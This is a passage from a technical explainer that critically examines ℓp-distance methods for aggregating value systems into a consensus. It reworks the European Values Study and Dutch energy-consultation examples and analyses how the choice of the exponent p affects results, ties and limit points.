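| Matrix by maximum, weights by maximum | 0.457, 0.158, 0.255, 0.170 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| Direct, by sum | 0.536, 0.179, 0.179, 0.106 | 1, then 2 and 3 tie, 4 |
| Direct, by maximum | 0.453, 0.184, 0.212, 0.151 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |

The weights in the fourth row add up to 1.04 and don't match the order printed beside them. The last weight is probably a misprint for 0.130, which would fix both problems.

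Object 1 comes first every time, but the order of the others depends on the route. The route through a consensus matrix requires a choice between sum and maximum at each of its two steps, while the direct route requires only one such choice. With four decision makers, the consensus matrix by sum is also not unique, because 10 of its 12 comparisons between different objects have an interval of equally good medians. The published matrix rates object 3 as 7 times as important as object 4, but any number from 1/3 to 7 is just as close to the four opinions. The first two rows of the table, which disagree about the order of objects 3 and 4, both depend on the choice of 7.

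## What the method gave on two real datasets

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on two datasets. In the first, the stakeholders are 34 European countries with graded preferences and judgements. In the second, they are 795 participants in a Dutch municipality's consultation, whose judgements are all 0 or 1. In 2022 Lera-Leri and colleagues described the European example, the earlier of the two, as a simplified illustration not meant to give realistic insights about European values.

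### How survey answers became European value systems

The European Values Study is a large survey programme on basic values such as well-being, solidarity and democracy. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, parenthood by homosexual couples (which the 2022 paper calls adoption) and divorce. All the numbers come from three survey questions.

The preferences come from the question "How important is religion in your life?" Lera-Leri and colleagues divided the answers into "important" and "not important". A country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness is the share of its citizens in the "important" group, and its preference for permissiveness is the remaining share. In Spain 40% called religion important, so Spain's preferences are 0.40 and 0.60.

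The judgements come from two further questions, one on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and one on whether divorce can be justified. The answers of a country's religious citizens became its judgements under religiosity, and the answers of its non-religious citizens became its judgements under permissiveness. These are the entries for four of the countries:

| Country | Preference for religiosity | Homosexual parenthood, religiosity | Divorce, religiosity | Homosexual parenthood, permissiveness | Divorce, permissiveness |
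|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Italy | 0.66 | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Azerbaijan | 0.60 | −0.83 | −0.32 | −0.85 | −0.13 |
| Georgia | 0.94 | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.32 |

This conversion makes strong assumptions because the question behind the preferences mentions only religion. It treats anyone who doesn't find religion important as preferring permissiveness, including a strict conservative who never goes to church. It also counts a devout person who cares a great deal about sexual freedom fully for religiosity.

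The conversion also treats a share of people as a strength of preference. A country at 0.60 could be one where everybody leans slightly towards religiosity, or one where 60% strongly favour it and 40% strongly oppose it. The method treats these countries the same, although a compromise at 0.5 would suit the first much better than the second.

The judgements are the least convincing part. By definition, each entry measures how far an action promotes a value. Denmark's 0.53 would then mean that divorce promotes religiosity, but it actually means that religious Danes tend to accept divorce. Azerbaijan's −0.85 would mean that parenthood by homosexual couples harms permissiveness, which makes little sense for a value that Lera-Leri and colleagues chose for its connection with sexual freedom. The entries make sense as the opinions of two groups, religious people and permissive people. On that reading,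 though, Georgia's judgements under permissiveness come from 6% of Georgians and Czechia's from 78% of Czechs, and the method gives both the same influence when countries count equally.

### Religiosity or permissiveness

Lera-Leri and colleagues computed the consensus twice, once giving every country equal influence and once giving each country influence proportional to its population. The table shows the consensus preference for religiosity. A value above 0.5 puts religiosity first.

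| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Influence by population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

With equal influence, religiosity comes first in every column. With influence weighted by population, permissiveness comes first at p = 1 and p = 2, and the order flips between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = ∞ influence has no effect, so the two rows match.

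The 2022 paper prints the entries of all 34 countries, so readers can check the results with equal influence. Averaging each column reproduces the published figures for p = 2 to within 0.001. At p = ∞ the preference is 0.58, midway between the lowest value, Czechia's 0.22, and the highest, Georgia's 0.94. Lera-Leri and colleagues rightly attribute the rise towards religiosity to Georgia. Without Georgia, the most religious country would be Montenegro, at 0.87, and the consensus would be 0.545.

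The figure for p = 1 is less certain. Religion is important to a majority in 17 countries and to a minority in the other 17. The two middle countries are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, so every number from 0.48 to 0.51 is an equally good consensus. That range includes numbers on both sides of 0.5, so the data don't determine whether the consensus prefers religiosity at p = 1. Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.504 and conclude that it slightly does, but 0.504 is just where the solver stopped.

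The rules for choosing among equally good answers disagree here too. Averaging the two middle numbers gives 0.495, which puts permissiveness first, while taking the limit as p falls towards 1 gives about 0.509, which puts religiosity first. With equal influence, religiosity leads at every p above 1, so the problem arises only in the utilitarian case. That case is supposed to represent the majority, but here there is no majority. If the share of Russians who called religion important had been two percentage points lower, permissiveness would have led 18 to 16. That change is within the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points for a share close to one half in a survey of 1,500 people.

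### Countries or citizens

The flip under population influence happens because the religious side has fewer people but larger residuals from 0.5, and large residuals count for more as p rises. Germany, France, Britain and Spain all lie between 0.36 and 0.40, not far below indifference, while the populous countries on the religious side lie further out, with Italy at 0.66, Poland at 0.80 and Romania at 0.82.

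Religiosity's first place at p = 3 depends on treating countries as the stakeholders. At p = 2, with influence by population, the consensus is a weighted mean of national shares, so it is roughly the share of all inhabitants of the 34 countries who call religion important, 49.5%. If each citizen were a stakeholder instead, giving 1 if religion is important to them and 0 if not, just over half would give 0. When all entries are 0 or 1, the consensus favours the majority at every finite p, so permissiveness would come first. At p = ∞ the two values would tie.

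Grouping has this effect because it hides disagreement inside a country. A Polish citizen who doesn't care for religion is among the people furthest from a consensus that favours it, but in the national figures this person counts only as part of Poland's 0.80. Someone who raises p to protect people with unusual views protects unusual countries instead, and may make things worse for minorities within them. Lera-Leri and colleagues allow any kind of party to be a stakeholder, but do not discuss how the choice affects the result.

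### The European judgements

The consensus judgements changed more than the preferences did:

| Influence and exponent | Homosexual parenthood, religiosity | Divorce, religiosity | Homosexual parenthood, permissiveness | Divorce, permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, p = 1 | −0.288 | 0.013 | −0.054 | 0.318 |
| Equal, p = 2 | −0.224 | 0.031 | −0.032 | 0.315 |
| Equal, p = 3 | −0.200 | 0.029 | −0.029 | 0.280 |
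| Population, p = 1 | 0.007 | 0.123 | 0.187 | 0.503 |
| Population, p = 2 | −0.128 | 0.111 | 0.059 | 0.400 |
| Population, p = 3 | −0.154 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.364 |
| Either, p = ∞ (2024) | −0.148 | 0.027 | −0.077 | 0.159 |

With equal influence, the consensus disapproves of homosexual parenthood and mildly approves of divorce at every p. With influence by population, it approves of both actions under both values at p = 1, but becomes less favourable to homosexual parenthood as p rises. Lera-Leri and colleagues concluded that from p = 3 onwards the two kinds of influence give the same trend on all the consensus values. This holds for the order of the two values, but at p = 3 the consensus on homosexual parenthood under permissiveness is still slightly positive with influence by population and slightly negative with equal influence.

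The population row at p = 1 also illustrates how a weighted median works. Each number in it matches some country's entry, after rounding, but the country varies by column. The matches are with Switzerland, Italy, Portugal and, in the last column, Britain or Spain, while the preference of 0.444 matches Austria's. The utilitarian consensus for Europe therefore combines the opinions of at least five countries, and no single country holds all of them.

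The 2022 and 2024 papers give different values for three of the four judgements at p = ∞, although they use the same data. Two of the differences are 0.01 or less, but for divorce under permissiveness the 2022 paper gives 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159. Both sets of values are correct, because at p = ∞ only the entry with the widest spread has a single best value. That entry is homosexual parenthood under permissiveness, which runs from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so its consensus value is −0.075 and the largest residual is 0.775. Every other judgement can take any value within 0.775 of all 34 countries' values. For divorce under permissiveness, the extremes are −0.45 in Armenia and 0.76 in Sweden, so any value from −0.015 to 0.325 is optimal.

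Calculating the ranges of equally good answers from the country table, with equal influence, gives:

| Entry | Best answers at p = 1 | Printed | Best answers at p = ∞ | Printed in 2022 | Printed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for religiosity | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.504 | 0.58 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Homosexual parenthood, religiosity | −0.41 to −0.27 | −0.288 | −0.235 to −0.055 | −0.158 | −0.148 |
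| Divorce, religiosity | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.013 | −0.215 to 0.275 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Homosexual parenthood, permissiveness | −0.10 to −0.02 | −0.054 | −0.075 | −0.077 | −0.077 |
| Divorce, permissiveness | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.318 | −0.015 to 0.325 | 0.234 | 0.159 |

All the printed figures are within their ranges, allowing for rounding. At p = 1 the ranges for the judgements exclude 0, so their signs are certain and only the preference is in doubt. At p = ∞ the preference is fixed, but both judgements of divorce could be positive or negative. The egalitarian consensus therefore doesn't determine whether divorce is acceptable, even though both papers print a mild approval.

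The judgements printed in 2024 are all within 0.005 of the midrange of their entries, so a reader who wants a reproducible egalitarian consensus should use those rather than the 2022 ones. The 2024 judgements still depend on very few countries. At p = ∞, Iceland and Azerbaijan alone set the consensus on homosexual parenthood under permissiveness, even though Iceland is the least populous of the 34 countries.

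### How points and comments became Dutch value systems

The Dutch data come from an online consultation that the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in April and May 2020. Earlier sustainable energy projects had met with public resistance, and the municipality wanted residents to help shape its energy policy. The 1,376 participants distributed 100 points among six options, which the organisers had developed with a panel of 45 citizens. Participants could then explain in writing why they had given points to an option.

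| Option | Average points | Value that the comments mention most |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | Leadership (349 of 604 mentions) |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | Self-determination (305 of 590) |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness (102 of 197) |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Nature and landscape (269 of 392) |
| 5. Energy storage for the Netherlands | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness (89 of 160) |
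| 6. Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness (58 of 155) |

Four annotators read the comments, marked the words that expressed values and agreed on a list of 18. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, kept only the values with at least 250 mentions. That left cooperation and the four values in the table. The other 13 can't appear in any consensus, however much they mattered to the people who mentioned them.

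To estimate each person's ranking of the five values, Siebert and colleagues relied on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. A value that influenced someone's choice should therefore appear in the reasons they give. When the points and the comments conflict, the method goes by the comments.

The estimate begins with a matrix that is the same for everybody. In the extended version, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 comments on that option mention it:

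| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 | Option 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues print the same matrix with a 1 for cooperation under option 4, where only 17 comments mention it.

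As in the earlier example, each value receives the points of every option for which it is relevant. Three corrections then adapt the result to the individual, in this order:

1. The first compares a person's comments on different options. If someone defends option 1 with leadership and option 2 with self-determination, the first comment suggests that leadership matters more and the second suggests the opposite. The method resolves this by making self-determination irrelevant to option 1 and leadership irrelevant to option 2, for this person only.
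2. The second compares the comments with the ranking so far. If a value that the person mentions for an option ranks below one that the person doesn't mention, the method makes the unmentioned value irrelevant to that option.
3. The third breaks ties in favour of a value that the person mentions somewhere.

Suppose that this participant gave 60 points to option 1 and 40 to option 2. The totals develop as follows:

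| | Starting matrix | After correction 1 | After correction 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Leadership | 100 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Cooperation | 100 | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-determination | 100 | 40 | 40 | 2 |

The points alone give no information about how this person ranks the values, because all five values are relevant to both options in the starting matrix. The first correction temporarily worsens the result by ranking the two mentioned values last. The second fixes this by removing the unmentioned values from both options. The third changes nothing, because the person mentions none of the three tied values.

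Siebert and colleagues compared the estimates with those of human evaluators. Resolving the conflicts between points and comments improved the agreement, and the three corrections together gave the best agreement. Reversing the order of the first two corrections gave worse results.

### The Dutch ranking

Of the 1,376 participants who distributed points, 876 wrote at least one comment. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of 795 participants, which leaves out 42% of those who distributed points. Each of the 795 had the same influence.

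| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 2.78 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Only three different rankings of the five values occur here. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness ties with nature and landscape, ahead of the other three, which also tie. For the published exponents from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness comes first, nature and landscape comes second, and the other three remain tied. At p = ∞, all five tie.

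The two values tie at the top for p = 1 because the consensus is then the median rank. Ranks are whole numbers, so with 795 participants each median is a whole number too, and both values have a median rank of 2 even though cost-effectiveness has a clearly better average rank. At p = 2 the consensus is the average, which Siebert and colleagues also used to combine the rankings in their paper.

The tie at p = ∞ would occur in almost any large group. The midrange is 3 for any value that one person ranks first and another ranks fifth, and among 795 people someone nearly always gives a value each of those ranks. The egalitarian ranking therefore becomes less informative as more people take part, which is odd for a method meant for public consultations.

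The starting matrix, rather than the participants, may have produced much of the order from p = 2 to 10. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options in that matrix, so it starts with the highest possible total for everyone. Nature is relevant to five. The table compares the published consensus with three simple ways of ordering the values. The third column applies the starting matrix to the average points, and the fourth applies the consensus judgements at p = 2 instead.

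| | Mentions in the comments | Total from the starting matrix | Total from the consensus judgements | Published position at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 509 | 92.8 | 10.8 | 2.14 |
| Nature and landscape | 433 | 83.5 | 8.9 | 2.53 |
| Leadership | 458 | 60.2 | 15.3 | 2.90 |
| Cooperation | 307 | 64.9 | 8.3 | 2.90 |
| Self-determination | 391 | 63.7 | 10.7 | 2.91 |

The published positions follow the starting matrix closely, with cost-effectiveness first, nature second and the others close together. If cooperation had a 1 under option 4, it would rise to 79.9 but still be third. Leadership would be second by number of mentions and first by the consensus judgements.

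This doesn't prove that the starting matrix decided the order, because the corrections act on each person separately. But they can act on an option only if the person's comment on it mentions one of the five values. The participants wrote 3,229 comments with 2,098 mentions of these values, so at least 35% of the comments mention none of them. The method can't use those comments to correct the starting matrix, and it can't correct the matrix for options that received points without a comment. Liscio and colleagues accept that other starting matrices would be equally valid, but nobody has published the consensus ranking for a different one.

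### The Dutch judgement matrix

The judgement matrix has 30 entries, each of which records whether a participant considers a value relevant to an option. At p = 2 the consensus entry is the share of participants who do. The largest shares are:

- leadership for option 1, 45.2%;
- self-determination for option 2, 39.6%;
- nature and landscape for option 4, 34.9%.

Cooperation for option 2 follows at 17.7%, and no other share exceeds 13.4%.

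No share reaches 50%, so all 30 entries are 0 at p = 1. At p = ∞ all 30 are 0.5, because for each entry at least one participant gave 1 and at least one gave 0.

Neither matrix gives a policymaker a reason to prefer one option to another, however the consensus ranks the values, because the matrix of zeros connects no value with any option and the matrix of halves connects every value equally with every option. The connection between leadership and a municipality that takes the lead, which 45.2% of the participants made, disappears at p = 1 along with connections that almost nobody made. At p = ∞ it is no stronger than the connection between leadership and becoming a major energy supplier, which three people made.

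Since the entries are all 0 or 1, the formula for two camps gives the consensus at every exponent in between:

| Value and option | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 10 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, option 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Nature and landscape, option 4 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Cost-effectiveness, option 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
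| Leadership, option 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The entries keep the same order at every finite p above 1, but the gaps between them change. The gap between the strongest and weakest connections is widest at around p = 2. For this matrix, choosing an exponent to favour minorities mostly makes the connections harder to tell apart, without making a new one stand out.

The matrices used in the aggregation appear to record what participants wrote, with a 0 usually meaning that the participant did not mention that value for that option. This would explain why the matrices are so sparse, with an average of only 2.8 ones in 30 cells. Under the estimation method, a person who writes nothing about option 6 should keep the starting matrix's 1 for cost-effectiveness there, so the average for that cell should be close to 1. The published average is 0.075, or about 60 people, and 58 comments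 on option 6 mention cost-effectiveness. The other 29 averages also match the number of mentions divided by 795, to within about ten people.

If a participant doesn't mention a value, that is only weak evidence that they consider it irrelevant. Participants can comment only on options to which they gave points, so popular options collect more ones than unpopular ones. The columns of the p = 2 matrix sum to 0.79 for option 1, 0.78 for option 2, 0.52 for option 4, and between 0.20 and 0.26 for the other three. The first three places are the same as in the ranking by points. The consensus judgements therefore mix how popular an option is with which values people associate with it. We could separate the two by dividing each count by the number of people who commented on that option. Some entries might then exceed 50%, and the consensus at p = 1 would no longer be empty. For example, leadership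 accounts for 58% of all value mentions in the comments on option 1, and nature and landscape for 69% of those on option 4.

The other remedy is to look for several agreements, each for a different group of participants, instead of a single consensus. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues did this with the same Dutch value systems.

### What the studies did not test

Neither study reports showing the computed consensus to the people whose value systems went into it, so we don't know whether the Dutch participants would recognise the ranking as a fair summary of their views, or whether they would prefer the version for p = 1, 2 or 10. A fairly inexpensive follow-up survey could show each participant two or three versions and ask which one they could accept. The answers would also help with the choice of p.

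It is also uncertain whether participants would accept the inputs. In the study by Siebert and colleagues, human evaluators judged the estimated rankings, but the participants did not confirm them. Liscio and colleagues propose that an AI system should ask the participants whose points and comments conflict most whether it has understood their reasons. In their experiment, however, the answers came from existing annotations, and choosing participants this way did no better than standard methods of choosing which comments to label. The survey behind the European data didn't ask citizens who call religion important whether they prefer it to permissiveness.

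Lera-Leri and colleagues present the method as support for policymakers, but they don't use either consensus to choose among the six energy options or to recommend anything about divorce or adoption. Doing so would show whether the differences between exponents matter in practice. The Dutch judgements at p = 1 and p = ∞ couldn't be used to choose an energy option, because they give all six the same score.

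## The value of p beyond which little changes

Raising p moves the consensus from the majority's view towards the midpoint between the extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed two values of p in 2022 to help decide how far to raise it. The transition point is the p whose consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and the egalitarian consensus. The limit point is the p beyond which the consensus is practically egalitarian, so raising p further should make little difference.

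### The transition point

To find the transition point, we compute the consensus for many values of p and measure how far each one is from the two ends. For ranks, the transition point is the p at which

‖R⁽¹⁾ − R⁽ᵖ⁾‖_p = ‖R⁽ᵖ⁾ − R⁽∞⁾‖_p

where R⁽ᵖ⁾ is the consensus for exponent p. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the exponents below this point the utilitarian zone and those above it the egalitarian zone.

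The European preferences contain only one free number, the preference for religiosity, so the transition point is the p at which that number is halfway between its values at p = 1 and p = ∞. With influence by population, those values are 0.444 and 0.580, and the preference reaches the halfway value, 0.512, at about p = 2.6.

When there are several entries, the transition point is a kind of average over them. In the Dutch consultation, the distances from the utilitarian and egalitarian consensuses are 0.67 and 0.72 at p = 3, and 0.75 and 0.59 at p = 4, so they are equal a little above p = 3. But at p = 3 the position of cost-effectiveness has moved only 31% of the way from its utilitarian to its egalitarian value, while that of nature and landscape has moved 65%. Nature and landscape is halfway at about p = 2, and cost-effectiveness at about p = 5.

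Ties at either end also make the transition point ambiguous. With equal influence, every number from 0.48 to 0.51 is a best answer for the European preference at p = 1. The transition point can be anywhere from just under 2 to about 2.7, depending on which of these the solver returns.

### Two tests for the limit point

The two papers define the limit point differently. In 2022 the test was closeness to the egalitarian consensus, relative to the distance between the two ends:

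‖J⁽ᵖ⁾ − J⁽∞⁾‖_p / ‖J⁽¹⁾ − J⁽∞⁾‖₁ < ε

Here ε is a small tolerance. In 2024 Lera-Leri and colleagues looked instead at how much the minimised distance U_p falls when p goes up by 1:

(U_{p−1} − U_p) / U_p < ε

Neither paper gives the ε it used. The 2024 results are:

| Data | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch ranks | near 3 | 13 |
| Dutch judgements | near 3 | 15 |
| European preferences, influence by population | between 2 and 3 | 6 |
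| European judgements, influence by population | between 2 and 3 | 7 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that both landmarks depend on the data, so a decision-maker has to compute them afresh for each dataset.

### The published procedure for choosing p

The 2024 article recommends three steps:

1. Plot the distance from the consensus to each end for a range of p, once for the preferences and once for the judgements.
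2. Mark the utilitarian, egalitarian and fully egalitarian zones on both plots.
3. Combine the plots. Exponents below both transition points form the joint utilitarian zone, and exponents above both form the joint egalitarian zone. Those in between form a mixed zone, where one part of the value system leans one way and the other part leans the other way.

The 2022 paper gives p = 2.5 as an example of the mixed zone. When influence is weighted by population, this value is egalitarian for the European judgements but slightly utilitarian for the preferences. Someone who wants the same leaning in both parts can avoid this zone or choose a separate exponent for each part.

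The procedure helps a decision-maker who already knows whether to lean towards the majority or the minority, but it doesn't help them make that decision or choose an exponent within a zone. For the Dutch data, the joint egalitarian zone contains every exponent from a little above 3 to infinity.

The zone boundaries also don't match the exponents at which the conclusions change. The Dutch ranking of values is the same at all the published exponents from 2 to 10, although the transition point lies in that range. In the European data with influence by population, religiosity overtakes permissiveness at about p = 2.2, well inside the utilitarian zone. The judgement of homosexual parenthood under religiosity turns from positive to negative between p = 1 and p = 2, and the one under permissiveness does so only after p = 3. A list of such exponents would probably be more useful to a policymaker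 than the zones, and the same calculations provide it.

### What the minority gains and the average person loses

In their 2024 article, Lera-Leri and colleagues also offer the distribution of the residuals as an aid to choosing p. As p rises, the largest residual falls and the mean residual grows. They leave the decision-maker to judge whether the gain for the minority justifies the loss for everyone else.

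The trade-off looks favourable for the Dutch ranks, where raising p from 1 to ∞ reduces the largest residual from 3.0 to 2.0 and increases the mean by at most 8%. It is much less favourable for the Dutch judgements, where the largest residual falls from 1.0 to 0.5 but the mean rises from close to 0 to 0.5, which the article describes as a sevenfold increase.

The published matrix for p = 2 implies a somewhat smaller increase. The consensus at p = 1 is all zeros, so the mean residual there equals the share of ones in the participants' matrices, which is 0.093. A value of 0.5 is about 5.4 times that.

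Since these entries are all 0 or 1, the formula for two camps also gives the residuals in between:

| Dutch judgements | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 5 | p = 15 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean residual | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Largest residual | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

As p increases, the mean residual rises early, but the largest residual falls mostly at higher values of p. At p = 3, the mean is already 2.6 times what it was at p = 1, while the largest has fallen by only 6%. This is because the largest residual belongs to the three people who connected leadership with becoming a major energy supplier, and three people can move the consensus against 792 only when p is high.

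In the European data, the country with the most to gain is Georgia, whose preference for religiosity is 0.94. With influence by population, the published consensuses give these residuals for Georgia:

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia's residual | 0.496 | 0.445 | 0.419 | 0.360 |

By p = 3, Georgia has 57% of the reduction in its residual that p = ∞ would bring. For most people in other countries, the residual grows as p rises. Weighted by approximate 2021 national populations, the average residual rises from about 0.13 at p = 1 to about 0.16 at p = ∞.

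### Do the published limit points mark the end of change?

The consensus at the limit point should be practically the same as at p = ∞, but in the Dutch results it is not. The limit point for the judgements is 15, and the egalitarian consensus (p = ∞) is 0.5 for every entry. At p = 15, the entry with a mean of 0.452 is at 0.497, but the entry with a mean of 0.004 is only at about 0.40.

The limit point for the ranks is p = 13. At p = 10, the published ranking still has cost-effectiveness first and nature and landscape second, although all five values tie at p = ∞. Extrapolating from the published positions gives cost-effectiveness a position of about 2.80 at p = 13, so the order still holds at the limit point and disappears at some larger p.

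A small change in U_p from one exponent to the next doesn't mean that little change is left. With ε = 0.05, the 2024 test applied to the published Dutch matrix gives a limit point of 15, the same as in the article, so the article may have used this tolerance. At p = 15 the fall in U_p is 4.5%. But U₁₅ is about 0.93 and U_∞ is 0.5, so U_p still falls by almost half as p grows, in ever smaller steps.

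For large p, U_p behaves roughly like

U_p ≈ U_∞ · K^(1/p)

where K is, loosely, the number of residuals near the maximum. It is about 11,500 for the Dutch judgements. The relative fall from p − 1 to p is then about ln K / (p(p − 1)), so it shrinks with the square of p. The distance between the consensus and its egalitarian value shrinks only in proportion to p, as the next part shows, so the test is satisfied long before the consensus has arrived.

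The test also depends on the scale of the participants' influences, which has no effect on the consensus. Doubling everyone's influence leaves every consensus unchanged but multiplies U_p by 2^(1/p). This factor is larger at p − 1 than at p, so the percentage fall from U_(p−1) to U_p increases. For the Dutch judgements at p = 15, it rises from 4.5% to 4.8%, which is not quite enough to move the limit point. However, giving each of the 795 participants an influence of 1/795 instead of 1 lowers the limit point from 15 to 8.

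This matters for the European data, where the influences are shares of the total population and add up to 1. With approximate populations, U_p for the preferences is about 0.26 at p = 1 and 0.22 at both p = 2 and p = 3, then rises to 0.36 at p = ∞. The test only limits how far U_p can fall, so a rise always passes it, and the limit point would be 3. The published limit of 6 must come from a different calculation, perhaps one with influences on another scale.

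Salas-Molina and colleagues use w_i^p in place of w_i in the distance, which solves part of the problem. Doubling every influence then doubles U_p at every exponent, so the relative fall stays the same. But duplicating every stakeholder still raises the limit point without changing the consensus.

The 2022 test is based on the consensus itself, but it divides an ℓp distance by an ℓ1 distance, which adds up all the entries and is much larger when there are many of them. With the 30 Dutch judgements, the ratio falls below 5% at p = 4, even though the average entry is still 0.215 away from 0.5, which is 43% of the distance between 0 and 0.5.

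It can also go wrong when the egalitarian consensus isn't unique. The 2022 paper printed an egalitarian consensus of 0.234 for divorce under permissiveness. As p increases, the consensus with equal influence falls from 0.280 at p = 3 towards the midrange, 0.155, so it passes 0.234, and the distance to the printed consensus shrinks and then grows. The 2024 figures are close enough to the midranges to avoid this.

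Trevorrow and Ajmeri use a similar cut-off in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, where they treat p = 10 as equivalent to p = ∞. For data from the European Social Survey they find a transition point of 2.2. Elsewhere in their method they raise p in steps of 0.1 and stop when a step changes the result by less than 0.005. If 90% of the influence is at 0 and 10% at 1, a rule like this applied to the consensus entry would stop at p = 4.1. The entry would be 0.33 there, compared with 0.44 at p = 10 and 0.5 at p = ∞. In their survey data the consensus preferences at p = 1 and p = 10 differ by only 0.02, so the approximation probably did little harm there.

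### How fast the consensus approaches the midpoint

The formula for two camps, x = (a + r b) / (1 + r), shows how much change is left at any p. If the camp at the lower number, a, has more influence than the one at b, the consensus lies below the midpoint, (a + b)/2, by

gap = ((b − a)/2) · (1 − r)/(1 + r)

We can write r as e^(−L/(p−1)), where L = ln(W_a / W_b). When p is large, the exponent is close to 0, so 1 − r is about L/(p − 1) and 1 + r is about 2. This gives

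gap ≈ (b − a) · ln(W_a / W_b) / (4(p − 1))

Halving the gap between the consensus and its p = ∞ limit requires roughly doubling p. For a 90/10 split between 0 and 1, the gap falls to 0.01 only at p ≈ 56. The table gives the exponents for other splits.

| Split of influence | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | p ≈ 3 | p ≈ 11 |
| 90 to 10 | p ≈ 12 | p ≈ 56 |
| 99 to 1 | p ≈ 24 | p ≈ 116 |
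| 794 people to 1 | p ≈ 34 | p ≈ 168 |

The value of p beyond which little changes grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the split. For a 50/50 split, the consensus is the same for every p above 1.

With more than two opinions, the same formula holds approximately at large p, because only the stakeholders at the two extremes affect the result much. W_a and W_b are then the influence of the stakeholders at the lowest and highest numbers. The published Dutch ranks show this pattern. If the gap shrinks like 1/(p − 1), multiplying it by p − 1 should give a constant.

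| Cost-effectiveness | p = 3 | p = 5 | p = 7 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from its egalitarian position, 3 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Distance × (p − 1) | 1.38 | 1.96 | 2.22 | 2.34 |

The product is levelling off. If it stays at 2.34 or a little more, cost-effectiveness comes within 0.05 of position 3 at about p = 50, and the five values do not all tie until then.

In general regression problems, approaching a p = ∞ solution by increasing p is called the Pólya algorithm, after a 1913 paper by George Pólya. In *Rate of convergence of the discrete Pólya algorithm*, Egger and Huotari (1990) showed that when the permitted answers form a subspace, as they do in the consensus problem without constraints, the distance to the limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/p, and that no better rate holds in general.

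*Rate of Convergence of the Discrete Polya Algorithm from Convex Sets* (Marano, Navas and Quesada, 2002) works out an example that amounts to two camps. The data drop from a + 1 to a − 1, and the closest sequence that never decreases is a constant. When the values at a + 1 have total weight S out of N, p times the constant's distance from the midpoint a tends to ½ ln(S/(N − S)) as p grows. This agrees with the formula above for camps that are 2 apart.

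"Computing a consensus value system by minimising ℓp distance" also reports an earlier result by Quesada and Navas, which implies that the consensus sometimes approaches its limit much faster. The distance to the limit is then proportional to aᵖ/p for some number a below 1, so each increase of 1 in p reduces it by at least a fixed percentage. For a consensus entry this happens when the two extremes have the same influence, because ln(W_a / W_b) is then 0. The European preferences with equal influence are an example, since only Czechia is at the lowest number and only Georgia at the highest. The distance at p = 50 is about 0.0002. With influence by population, Czechia counts almost three times as much as Georgia, and the distance at p = 50 is about 0.004.

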